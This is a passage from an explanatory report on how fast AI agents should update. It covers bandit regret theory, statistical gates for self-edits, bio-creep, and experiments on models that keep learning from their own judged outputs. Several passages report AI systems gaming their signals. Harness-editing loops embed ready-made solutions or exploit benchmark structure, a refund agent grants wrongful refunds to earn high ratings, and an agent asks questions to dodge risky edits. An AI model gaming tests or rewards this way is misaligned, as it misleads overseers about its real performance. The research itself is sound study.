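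Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, answered this for any number of options. They assume that each option's rewards come independently from a fixed normal distribution with variance 1, and that no option is worse than the best by more than √K. Under those conditions some M-batch policy has an expected regret of at most

polylog(K, T) · √K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

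where polylog(K, T) stands for powers of logarithms. They also proved that, if the batch sizes are set in advance, no policy can guarantee less than a constant times √K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). Choosing the sizes along the way could lower that bound by a factor of M² at most, which is small when M is.

For a million customers, leaving out constants, logarithms and √K, the formula gives:

| Batches M | Exponent of T | Regret for T = 1,000,000 |
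|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Each extra batch roughly halves the distance between the exponent and 1/2. The excess becomes negligible once 2^M is about log T, so M needs to be only about log₂ log T, or roughly 4 for a million customers. Gao and colleagues show that on the order of log log T batches are both sufficient and necessary, up to logarithmic factors. A stricter standard, under which regret can grow only like log T when the gap between options is fixed, requires on the order of log T batches.

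The timing of the checks matters a great deal. Under Perchet and colleagues' plan for three batches and two options, the shop would check its results after roughly 3,900 and 95,500 of a million customers, again ignoring constants. Half the customers get each answer until the results are clear. If the gap is 10 points, deciding at the first check leaves about 200 fewer customers satisfied than giving everyone the better answer from the start, and deciding at the second leaves about 4,800 fewer. Three equal batches would delay the first check until customer 333,000 and leave about 16,700 fewer satisfied.

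Perchet and colleagues' own theorem for two options has a smaller logarithmic term, but it requires 2^M ≤ log(2T)/6. Even with two batches, that condition holds only beyond 13 billion customers, so their simulations are better evidence for experiments of ordinary size. With normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 and between 10,000 and 40,000 participants, five batches did better than a standard algorithm that used roughly 50. In most of their other comparisons, the standard algorithm had lower regret but used many more batches. Using that many batches can be impractical when results are slow to arrive. In a medical study whose outcome takes six months to appear, three batches take a year and a half, and the 56 that the standard algorithm might use take 28 years.

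An agent's best answer usually depends on the customer, which makes the problem harder. *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies this case, assuming that rewards vary smoothly with the customer's characteristics. It shows that a nearly constant number of policy updates can match the best regret achievable with continuous updates.

These results are consistent with Cursor's argument for a five-hour cycle, because a bandit policy only chooses among existing options. If the shop already has three candidate instructions for returns, four or five well-timed decisions can be enough. It still takes many steps to train a model towards behaviour that no existing version has.

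### What late results cost when nothing changes

Batches delay all results until a fixed date. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied results that trickle in late, one by one. For options with fixed reward distributions, they proved that the expected regret is at most

E[regret without delay] + Σ Δᵢ · E[Gᵢ]

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that are outstanding at any time. If no result is more than τ customers late, Gᵢ is at most τ. With a gap of 10 points and a delay of 500 customers, late results cost the shop at most 50 satisfied customers, whether it runs the comparison for 10,000 customers or for 10 million.

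The method takes an algorithm designed for immediate results and adds a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm selects an option, it receives a stored result if there is one. If the queue is empty, the system keeps using that option until a result arrives. This works because each option's distribution of results is fixed, so a result from last week is as informative as one from today.

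### When the best option changes

Both sets of guarantees are much weaker if the world can change. In the worst case, an adversary can choose any sequence of rewards, and regret is measured against the best single option in hindsight. Without fixed distributions, old results can no longer stand in for new ones, so Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm in parallel, each of which waits for its own results. For an algorithm whose regret grows like √T, a constant delay of τ then multiplies the regret bound by √(τ + 1), about 22 for a delay of 500. They believe that delay really does add to regret when distributions are fixed and multiply it when an adversary chooses the rewards, but they had matching lower bounds only for learners that see the rewards of every option, including those they didn't choose.

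Rare updates do even worse. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) proves that with B batches, an adversary can force a regret of order T/B on any algorithm. With five batches over a million customers, regret can therefore be on the order of 200,000. Matching the best possible regret takes at least on the order of √(T/K) batches, or about 700 for two options, compared with the four or five that were enough in the fixed world.

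An online shop has no adversary of that kind, but one change at the wrong time does similar damage. Under the three-batch plan, the shop commits to an answer after 95,500 customers and never reconsiders. If the other answer becomes the better one at customer 200,000, again by 10 points, the shop keeps giving the worse answer and leaves 80,000 of the remaining 800,000 customers needlessly dissatisfied.

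For worlds that change within limits, *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) describes a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting", which is the lag-and-noise problem, and proves that no policy can keep the guarantee of the fixed world. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) gives lower bounds on regret in terms of V, the total change in rewards, and S, the number of changes. If changes are frequent, the bound is of order (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), or (KV/T)^(1/3) per customer, where V/T is the average drift. If changes are few, the bound is of order √(KST), which is the regret of S separate problems that each last T/S customers.

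The second bound is good news for a slow loop if somebody knows when each stretch begins. The shop knows when it changes its own returns policy and could restart a short batch plan that day, but it gets no notice when customers' habits shift or a supplier updates the underlying model. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two kinds of policy for abrupt changes at unknown times. One uses only a sliding window of recent results, and the other gives older results less weight. Both come within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

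### A change as a number

Some theorists do penalize changes by studying bandits with switching costs, where the learner loses one unit whenever it moves to a different option. The penalty hardly matters in a fixed world, since Perchet and colleagues' policy needs only on the order of log log T switches over T rounds. Against an adversary, it raises the unavoidable loss from order √T to nearly T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains that a learner switching on the order of T^(2/3) times loses that much to switching, while one that switches much less can't tell which option is better.

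*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since established the exact order, which is K^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/K) whenever that is below T. The earlier approach kept to one option throughout each block of time. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to results just before and just after a switch. Comparing those results largely cancels out conditions that affect both options alike, such as a busy season, so each switch yields more information.

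All these models assign the same penalty to every switch, whatever it changes. The shop's telephone staff can learn a new sentence about purchase dates in a minute, but new weights may change answers that nobody has thought to check. The burden of a switch depends on what changed and whether anyone explained it, and much of it falls on people who take no part in the loop. Regret is also calculated from true reward, but the shop has only star ratings, and customers give high ratings for wrong refunds too.

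The lag-and-noise formula also leaves out the effect of changes on staff. By this formula, the shop should refresh the agent several times a day under the fast drift, even if staff could absorb only one change a week. If the agent refuses a refund on Tuesday that it would have granted on Monday, the formula includes the reduction in error but not the work of the person who has to explain the refusal to the customer by telephone. The shop could add a penalty for each change, which would lengthen the best interval, but it would first have to find out how much each change burdens the people who work with the agent.

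## How can a loop tell a real improvement from chance, and what does checking cost?

The theory of how fast to adapt mostly assumes that corrections go in the right direction. In practice, a loop has to test whether a candidate update beats the current version, usually on a small test that a candidate that is no better can win by luck. A gate can block most of these false commits, but it needs test cases with known answers and rejects some good updates.

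### Keeping whatever scores higher

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 40 stored conversations. Agents built on language models often answer differently from one run to the next, and this one handles each conversation correctly 60% of the time. An engineer rewords an instruction without affecting accuracy. If the shop tests both versions, the new one scores higher about 45% of the time. Even an edit that lowers true accuracy by two percentage points scores higher about 38% of the time.

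With 4,000 conversations, the harmful edit would win only about 3% of the time. The useless edit would win almost half the time, because large tests rarely end in a tie. A larger test makes the loop less likely to keep a harmful edit, but if the loop keeps every winner, it will still make changes that don't improve the agent.

Choosing among many edits also inflates the winning score. If the shop tries 20 equally good edits on the 40 conversations and keeps the one that scores highest, its score will be, on average, about 14 points above its true accuracy.

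*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often agents that edit their own instructions keep edits that don't help. The agents were small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, solving school maths problems. In each round another model proposed one edit, and a "greedy" rule kept it if the score on 40 reused problems went up. ZayxShawn then tested every accepted edit on 120 other problems, and counted it as a false commit if it didn't raise accuracy there, and also as harmful if it lowered accuracy.

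In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a bad instruction that the proposing model could remove for a single large gain, and ran the loop five times for each model size. The other experiment had no large gain available and used three runs per size. The table compares the greedy rule with PACE's statistical gate.

| Experiment | Model size | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: false commits | Greedy: accuracy change | Gate: edits accepted per run | Gate: accuracy change |
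|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real gain | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| One real gain | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No real gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| No real gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No real gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate and the greedy rule differ much more clearly in false commits than in accuracy. When a real gain was available, the gate accepted only the useful edit, but at 1.5B the greedy agent ended up just as accurate. At 3B, a few harmful edits badly hurt some greedy runs, though ZayxShawn concedes that with only five runs, the 20-point gap could be chance. When there was no real gain to find, the greedy rule made 13 to 21 pointless changes per run, yet only the smallest model clearly got worse. The changes mostly didn't hurt the larger agents, but anyone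 working alongside one would have had to get used to each change.

The gate also needed about 18% fewer test problems than the greedy rule, because it stops testing as soon as the evidence is clear. A simpler test that compared the two versions on a fixed number of shared problems did equally well when the real gain was large. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from requiring solid evidence, whichever test is used.

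When the available gain was smaller, the gate missed part of it. ZayxShawn repeated the 1.5B experiment with a milder bad instruction, and removing it gained about 18 points. The greedy rule got all 18, though 17% of its commits were harmful, while the gate averaged 14. The gate probably refused the good edit in some runs, since it can only accept or refuse an edit.

### A bet on each disagreement

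PACE's gate gives both versions the same problems and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. On the remaining problems, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent should win at most half the time. The gate treats each disagreement as a bet. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on the candidate:

wealth × (1 + λ) if only the candidate is right
wealth × (1 − λ) if only the incumbent is right

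ZayxShawn set λ = 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the bet is at best fair, and the average wealth never rises above 1. The wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. This limit holds however often anyone checks the running total, so the test can stop early.

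Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With a mixed record, the typical growth per disagreement depends on the candidate's win rate p:

g = p · ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − λ)

Reaching 20 takes about ln(20)/g disagreements. At a win rate of 75%, g is 0.131 and the gate needs about 23.

| Share of disagreements won | Stake 0.5 | Stake 0.2 | Stake 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
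| 100% | 8 | 17 | 32 |
| 75% | 23 | 37 | 66 |
| 60% | wealth typically shrinks | 149 | 199 |
| 55% | wealth typically shrinks | wealth typically shrinks | 598 |

A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is a real improvement, but at a stake of 0.5 its wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per disagreement. Even with unlimited problems, it has less than a 49% chance of ever reaching 20. Lowering the stake to 0.2 makes acceptance likely but the test much longer. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of all cases, that candidate raises accuracy by four points, and the 149 disagreements needed at the lower stake require about 745 test cases. A 40-case test would produce about eight disagreements, and at a stake of 0.5 the candidate would have to win them all.

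This arithmetic also helps explain the missed gain. An improvement of 18 points is about seven more problems solved out of 40. If the candidate won seven and lost none, its wealth would be 17.1, just short of the threshold. ZayxShawn accordingly advises against using the gate when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would do more harm than a false commit.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 worthless candidates will commit up to five of them on average. The limit also depends on a worthless candidate having no better than an even chance of winning each disagreement. That may not be true if the model that proposed the edit had already seen the test problems and wrote the edit to suit them.

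### When the edits fit the test

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (October 2026) reports on 17 runs in which software rewrote a model's instructions using feedback from a set of validation examples. The average gain shrank from 7.9 points on those examples to 5.2 points on a separate test set. Of the 12 runs that improved on the validation examples, nine also improved on the test set.

Small validation sets make the problem worse. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two sets of instructions that both scored 16 out of 24 during development and then differed by more than eight points on 120 fresh examples. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also used 24 validation tasks, and found a smaller improvement on 500 tasks about other topics. The paper attributes the gap to choosing among candidates on a small sample with a noisy judge.

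Choosing the version that scores best on validation cases is still better than keeping the newest one. *VERSE* (2026) compared the two choices for loops that rewrite an agent's harness. The best-scoring version matched or beat the last version in 15 of 18 runs, with a lead of up to 6.8 points. In the other three, it trailed by at most 1.6 points. VERSE's optimizer receives data on which validation tasks each edit fixed or broke, so the validation score can overstate the agent's accuracy on new tasks.

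Even a fresh test set can miss overfitting if its cases resemble the old ones too closely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined what harness-editing loops had changed and attributed 89% of their gains, on average, to overfitting. Some harnesses contained ready-made solutions or exploited the way a benchmark's questions were built, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model. These shortcuts also work on unseen questions from the same benchmark, so a held-out score can look excellent. The shop would have the same problem if all its test conversations came from one template. It would need some cases from elsewhere, such as recent complaints or another product line, to see whether the agent had learned anything about returns.

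### Paying only for disagreement

Someone has to label each fresh case with the right answer, but the shop can avoid most of this work. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate process the same 10,000 return requests and make the same refund decision in 9,700. On those requests, both versions are right or both are wrong, so labeling them wouldn't show which version is more accurate. Staff need to label only the other 300. Even before they do, the shop knows that the versions' accuracy on the 10,000 requests differs by at most three percentage points.

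*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact in a testing method called DISCERN. Both versions first run on live traffic while software counts how often they disagree. If the disagreement rate is reliably below a chosen tolerance, say one percentage point, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements. If they label one in four, each labelled case counts four times in the estimated loss. DISCERN reports that the update is safe once the estimated loss is reliably below the tolerance, and raises an alarm once it is reliably above zero.

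For a disagreement rate ρ and a tolerance ε, the number of labels needed grows like ρ²/ε². Labelling ordinary traffic without first looking for disagreements requires on the order of ρ/ε² labels. Looking for disagreements first therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ρ, or 33 in the shop's case, ignoring constants. Balachandran also proves that no valid method can do fundamentally better.

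The observed savings were smaller but still large. Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models. Of these, 715 were classifiers built on existing text, document and image models, and 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. At a tolerance of one point, 56% of the tests on harmless classifier updates needed no labels. When the old and new models disagreed too often for that, the median test needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. DISCERN caught 651 of the 660 cases in which the new classifier was at least two points worse, and never flagged a harmless classifier update.

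The number of decisions an update changes isn't enough to show whether the update is harmful. One kind of update in the trial compressed part of the model to save computation, which an engineer might assume is safe. It changed 15% of decisions and lowered accuracy by 14 points at the median. An update that corrects a badly wrong agent could change just as many decisions and improve most of them.

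DISCERN lets people choose a case to label because it looks suspicious, but never because they already know how it turned out. If the shop labelled only requests that led to complaints, its estimate would be biased, since customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received. DISCERN also had trouble when the traffic shifted in sudden bursts. Its range for the difference missed the moving true value in 15.9% of trials, above the permitted 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the error rate to 6.5%.

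The guarantees don't cover open-ended text scored by a judge. Two versions of an agent will rarely write the same reply, so nearly every conversation would count as a disagreement, and a judge's opinion isn't a fixed right answer. The shop could use DISCERN to check refund decisions but would need another method to judge the tone or clarity of its agent's messages.

### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

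If a gate allows a small loss with each update, the losses can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. A company can win approval for a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can get steadily worse even though each one passed.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from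 one update to the next.

If sensitivity and specificity both start at 90%, the first update changes them to 87.5% and 91.25%. The second brings both to 88.75%, so the software is now worse on both measures than it was at the start, even though each update was acceptable. After 20 updates in this pattern, both would be at 77.5%. Feng and colleagues found that comparing each update only with the last approved version regularly allowed this kind of decline.

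Comparing every update with the original version limits how far quality can fall below the starting point, but it doesn't protect later gains. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives an invented example in which a robot's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version would still pass a check that allows a five-point drop from the first. Ma and Wu suggest moving the reference up whenever a test confirms that the current version is at least as good as the old reference. This would also suit Cursor's five-hour loop.

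Feng and colleagues propose a policy that compares each candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period. A second policy relaxes the limit each time the company proves a clear improvement. Both controlled bio-creep in the simulations, but their greater caution can lower average performance. When the proposed updates first improved for a long stretch and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, simply comparing each candidate with the last version gave the best average performance, because it required less evidence for each approval.

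Balachandran handles long sequences by dividing one allowance for errors among all future updates. With a total of 5%, the first update might get about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. Later updates need few extra labels, because the number required grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. This limits the risk of false verdicts, but an update correctly judged "safe" can still cause a loss smaller than the tolerance. At a tolerance of one point, 20 such updates in a row could cause a decline of nearly 20 points, so the company would still need to compare new versions with an older one.

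### Skills missing from the test

An update can also pass a fair test of current work and still weaken a skill that the test doesn't cover. For example, training the shop's agent on refunds can make it worse at warranty questions.

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents*, compared several rules for accepting updates across 11,300 simulated worlds. Each agent has several skills, scored from 0 to 1, and tasks for different skills arrive over time. Every proposed update improves the skill in current use and may help or harm skills the agent acquired earlier.

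| Rule for accepting updates | Average final score | Updates that harmed an earlier skill |
|---|---|---|
| Accept none | 0.475 | 0% |
| Accept all | 0.462 | 51.4% |
| Accept if the current skill improves | 0.464 | 51.1% |
| Also check one random earlier skill, then repair or refuse | 0.570 | 35.5% |
| SSPE: check a skill that looks at risk and one that looks safe, then repair or refuse | 0.681 | 24.8% |
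| Check every earlier skill, then repair or refuse | 0.889 | 0% |

Testing updates only on the current skill was almost useless, and agents tested this way ended up performing slightly worse than those that never changed. Checking one earlier skill at random made a large difference. Liu and colleagues' method, SSPE, uses a language model to predict which earlier skills an update might damage. It tests some of them and, if it finds damage, has the model rewrite the update while keeping the new gain.

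These results depend in large part on assumptions built into the simulation. By design, most side effects on earlier skills are harmful in the worlds where they occur, and an attempted repair succeeds 70% or 90% of the time. A rule that predicted damage and repaired it without running any tests scored 0.673, almost as high as SSPE. Within the simulation, then, repairing an update matters about as much as detecting the damage.

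Liu and colleagues also tried SSPE on a real GPT-5.4 agent that worked through spreadsheet tasks, search questions, tool use and document questions, in that order. The agent's final instructions scored 77.5% on new tasks, against 73.1% for a method that tested only current tasks and 72.5% for instructions that never changed. But chance may account for much of SSPE's lead. When the researchers allowed two or five repair attempts instead of one, the final scores fell to 73.1% and 70.3%, even though the loop accepted none of the extra repairs. Separate runs of nearly the same process thus differed by up to 7.2 points, more than SSPE's 4.4-point lead over the next-best method.

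### Ungated, gated and manual updating compared

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, October 2026) comes closest to testing fast and slow loops side by side. It simulates credit screening at a lender that receives an alert when a company owner's name matches an official designation, bad press or a political office. The software flags the owner if the current rules count that kind of match and the owner holds at least 25% of the company. Partway through the simulation, a regulator reinterprets the rules, and the software starts flagging far too many people.

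Analysts review every flag but only 5% of the cases the software clears, so they see all its false alarms but few of the people it wrongly clears. The ungated loop uses the latest 500 cases and accepts any change that reduces the visible errors. The gated loop tests the same kinds of change on a large set of old cases labelled under the new rules. It accepts a change only if the improvement is statistically clear and at most 0.5% of the previously correct answers become wrong. For manual updating, Akhtyamov assumed an engineer installs the correct rule after 2,000 cases.

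The table shows the extra errors over the 3,450 cases after the change, compared with software that had the correct rule from the start. Each figure is the average of ten runs at the middle of three severity levels.

| What the regulator changed | No adaptation | Ungated | Gated | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: the minimum stake rises | 498 | 139 | 82 | 295 |
| Scope: bad press alone no longer counts | 780 | 940 | 236 | 455 |
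| Structure: stakes multiply along a chain of companies | 498 | 1,126 | 228 | 293 |

In the scope case, the ungated loop did worse than no adaptation. It reduced false alarms by flagging fewer people of every kind, and by the end it missed 79.7% of those it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% for the gated loop. Few analysts would have noticed, because they rarely looked at cleared cases. Similarly, the ratings for the refund agent that learned to please customers didn't count the money it gave away.

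The ungated loop did well when the regulator raised the threshold. Flagging fewer people was the right response, so correcting the visible errors improved the system, and the loop made less than half as many extra errors as the manual process. A fast loop without a gate can therefore be better than a slow process if the signal it acts on agrees with the true goal. The gated loop did better still, and it lost little time because it could replay stored cases instead of waiting for new ones.

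Across all 90 runs, the gated loop accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none increased errors on a second set of old cases. The ungated loop accepted 550, and 309 of those increased errors on that set. But the gated loop was not only stricter. It also had full labels for past cases, while the ungated loop saw mostly false alarms. Akhtyamov didn't test a loop that had the full labels but kept any change with a better score, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the statistical test.

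Those labels have to follow the new rules. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the 470 that made exactly the right correction, because the old labels counted it as a mistake. If the shop shortens its return window to 14 days, it must recheck which of its stored refunds were right under the new rule before testing against them. A person has to write the rule, but software can then apply it to thousands of old cases.

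The gate also rejected correct changes when the labels were right. In the most severe structural case, the correct rule changed so many decisions that random errors alone pushed it past the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected it 24 times, and only five of the ten runs recovered. The gated loop averaged 500 extra errors in this case, compared with 408 for the manual process. Raising the limit to 1% let all ten runs recover without admitting a harmful change.

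The comparison with manual updating depends heavily on the assumed delay. In the scope case, software that didn't adapt made about 0.23 extra errors per case, so an engineer who took 1,040 cases to update it, instead of the assumed 2,000, would have matched the gated loop. The break-even delay is about 570 cases for the threshold change and 1,580 for the structural one. The gated loop also had an advantage because its old cases had the new labels as soon as the rules changed. If someone had taken 500 cases to write down the new rule, the gated loop would have made roughly 110 more errors in the scope case.

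The simulation did not use a language model. The agent was a fixed program with a 2% random error rate, and proposals were drawn at random from a short list that included the right answer. A language model could suggest changes that nobody had listed, some of them harder to test. The check for harmful changes was also weak, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the second set of old cases came from the same source as the first and followed the same rule. The contrast between the gated and ungated loops is more reliable than the gated loop's perfect record.

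### When a gate refuses too much

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if agents can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A gate that never accepts a false improvement must therefore refuse some real ones. Limiting the length of each test and the number of candidates makes a perfect gate possible, but only at identifying what counts as an improvement on the limited test.

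Ma and Wu show how much can be lost by using a strict gate. Their simulated robot learns to push objects that vary in how easily they move, taking on eight new tasks one after another. For each new task, the software proposes updates, and the gate tests them on new and old tasks. Every loop below was allowed up to 2,000 test pushes per task, though the ungated loops didn't use them.

| How the robot learns | Final success rate |
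|---|---|
| No updates | 31.4% |
| Ungated, training only on the new task | 28.1% |
| Ungated, training on new and stored old examples | 100% |
| Gated | 59.6% |

The gate caused no forgetting, but it missed 60.4% of the rounds where a good update was available. Training on old examples along with new ones already prevented forgetting, so the gate had little harm to prevent. Without those old examples, the ungated robot ended up worse than one that never learned anything.

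The choice of statistical test greatly affected how many updates were refused. One common formula uses only the range of possible outcomes, and needs 4,229 paired trials to confirm that an unchanged skill is still within five points of its old level. A formula that counts disagreements, as PACE and DISCERN do, needs 117. When Ma and Wu gave gates using each formula the same series of updates, the first accepted none and the second accepted 31.6%. With ten times as many test pushes, the second accepted 89%. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites this experiment when recommending that researchers report both how many errors a gate prevents and how many chances to learn it preserves.

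A simple calculation shows when a gate is worth having. Suppose a harmful update costs as much as a good one gains, the gate stops every harmful update, and a good update that the gate refuses never comes back. If the gate keeps a share s of good updates and a share h of all updates is harmful, the gate helps when

h > (1 − s)(1 − h)

A gate that keeps only 40% of good updates helps if more than 37.5% of proposed updates are harmful, while one that keeps 90% helps if more than about 9% are. Ma and Wu's better training method almost never produced a harmful update, so even a much more permissive gate would have slowed it down.

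*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) compared, on real four-legged robots, two versions of a system that learns to judge new ground. Both tested each update on recent data, and one also tested it on older data. The version with the additional test retained more of what it had learned earlier, but it accepted 53 of 80 updates, against 70 for the other. These two effects nearly cancelled out, with a final average error of 1.037 with the additional test and 1.036 without it.

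## What happens to systems that keep learning for weeks without review?

A deployed system produces much of the evidence for its own next update. If an update makes the shop's agent worse, the agent's conversations the next day will be worse too, and the loop will learn from them that night. A gate can interrupt this cycle, but some researchers have left it out and recorded what happens when a system keeps updating for days, weeks or a simulated year.

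### A year of nightly lessons

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran the longest of these experiments, using Qwen3 models small enough for a phone or laptop (0.6 or 1.7 billion weights). Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the fixed model. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to its attempts. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight the software trained the adapter on those and on recent lessons from earlier nights. Kongsilp calls each run of this process a life, and ran 127 of them. Most were two weeks long, and six were a year long.

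Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model reads a request, searches, and has 15 steps to buy something. The model also took regular tests, daily at first, on 50 shopping tasks it never trained on. Each test was scored from 0 to 100 on how well the purchases matched the requests. Kongsilp only recorded these scores, so a bad result never blocked an update.

The untrained model scored about 13. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, which no deployed system can count on, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. A model that judged its own attempts learned almost as fast at first and averaged 55 on day 7, but by day 14 it had fallen to 27. Telling the model what the user had said didn't help, and its score averaged 45 on day 7 and 23 on day 14.

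Kongsilp then ran five self-judging lives for a year to see whether they would recover. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at 0. A single life judged by the true outcome ended the year at 61, so a year of nightly training doesn't by itself ruin the model. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including some that froze earlier learning, but scores fell between day 7 and day 14 with all of them.

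Between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts that the model had accepted as good. This is a likely but unproven cause of the decline, because self-judging lives with more failures among their lessons didn't clearly do worse than those with fewer. Unlike the lives judged by the true outcome, the self-judging lives also gave the model a second try when it rejected an attempt, which could add further training data.

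### Thank you for trying

A system can also learn from its users' reactions instead of judging itself. Kongsilp trained a separate small model to classify each user's reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear. This classifier stayed fixed throughout a life, so the learning model couldn't influence how it was judged. With simulated users who reacted plainly to the outcome, the first version of the classifier passed on at most seven lessons per life in two weeks, but the average score still reached 40.

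Kongsilp next made the users more lifelike. When the model bought nothing, some of them thanked it warmly for trying and said they would look on their own. An improved second version of the reader mistook some of these thanks for approval. In three of five lives, it accepted one to three such failures on the first night. Those lives scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

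A few bad lessons could do so much damage partly because the skill was so simple. The untrained model completed a purchase on 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it completed a purchase on 99%, while the collapsed models did so on 4%. The purchases matched the requests about as well after training as before. The models had mostly learned either to press the "Buy Now" button or to stop pressing it. A subtler skill, such as applying a returns policy, might take longer to learn and to lose.

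The third version of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. When Kongsilp ran it on reactions saved from the earlier lives, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for approval, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This test somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the guide for labelling its training data included a near-copy of one of the give-ups in the test. In new lives, four of five stood between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth learned from one polite give-up on the first night and dropped to 0.

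### How one wrong lesson produces the next

In the collapsed lives, the model's own decisions contaminated its later training data. After the first bad night, the model stopped buying things. Simulated users who received nothing gave up politely about half the time, so 30 failed attempts a day would lead to about 15 polite give-ups. If the reader mistook 15.8% of those for approval, about two more failures would become lessons each night, with hardly any successful purchases to balance them. In the three lives that collapsed under the second reader, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failed attempts.

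A stricter reader can't reverse a collapse. In the life that collapsed under the third version, the model stopped producing successes to learn from, and the nightly training kept replaying its old failures. The score stayed at 0 for all 60 days.

In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a refund agent entered a similar cycle when one highly rated refund in its memory led it to give more. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, noticed when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits, and they changed the reward.

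This cycle also explains why some false commits do much more harm than others. Most of the agents that edited their own instructions for school maths performed no worse after their useless edits. Their test problems had fixed answers, so a bad edit in one round couldn't corrupt the evidence for the next. But in Kongsilp's lives, a bad update changed both the model and the data for the next update.

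Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81, where −1 would mean this always held). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model can only produce failures, so a low score also raises the share.

The first night gives better evidence because all the lives began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 ended in that range. A reader accepted at most six lessons on the first night, so one failed attempt could make up much of that night's training.

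### Clean lessons that faded

Keeping failures out of the lessons did not prevent decline over a longer period. Kongsilp extended the lives with the third reader to 60 days. The four that had survived the first night fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. Lives judged by the true outcome were still at about 62.

Kongsilp doesn't know why this happened. The clearest difference is the number of lessons. The third reader accepted an attempt only when approval was unmistakable, which was rare, so it accepted only 10% to 13% of the model's good attempts. The model got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge had the true outcome.

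Lessons also stay in use much longer when they are scarce. The nightly training replays a fixed number of recent examples, equal to about 45 shopping lessons. At 20 lessons a day, new ones replace them all in a little over two days. At two a day, this takes about three weeks, and the model trains on much the same few dozen purchases every night. It may have fitted them too closely. The remaining failures, between one and five lessons (2% to 10% of 45), would also stay in use for weeks. The second tries may have contributed as well.

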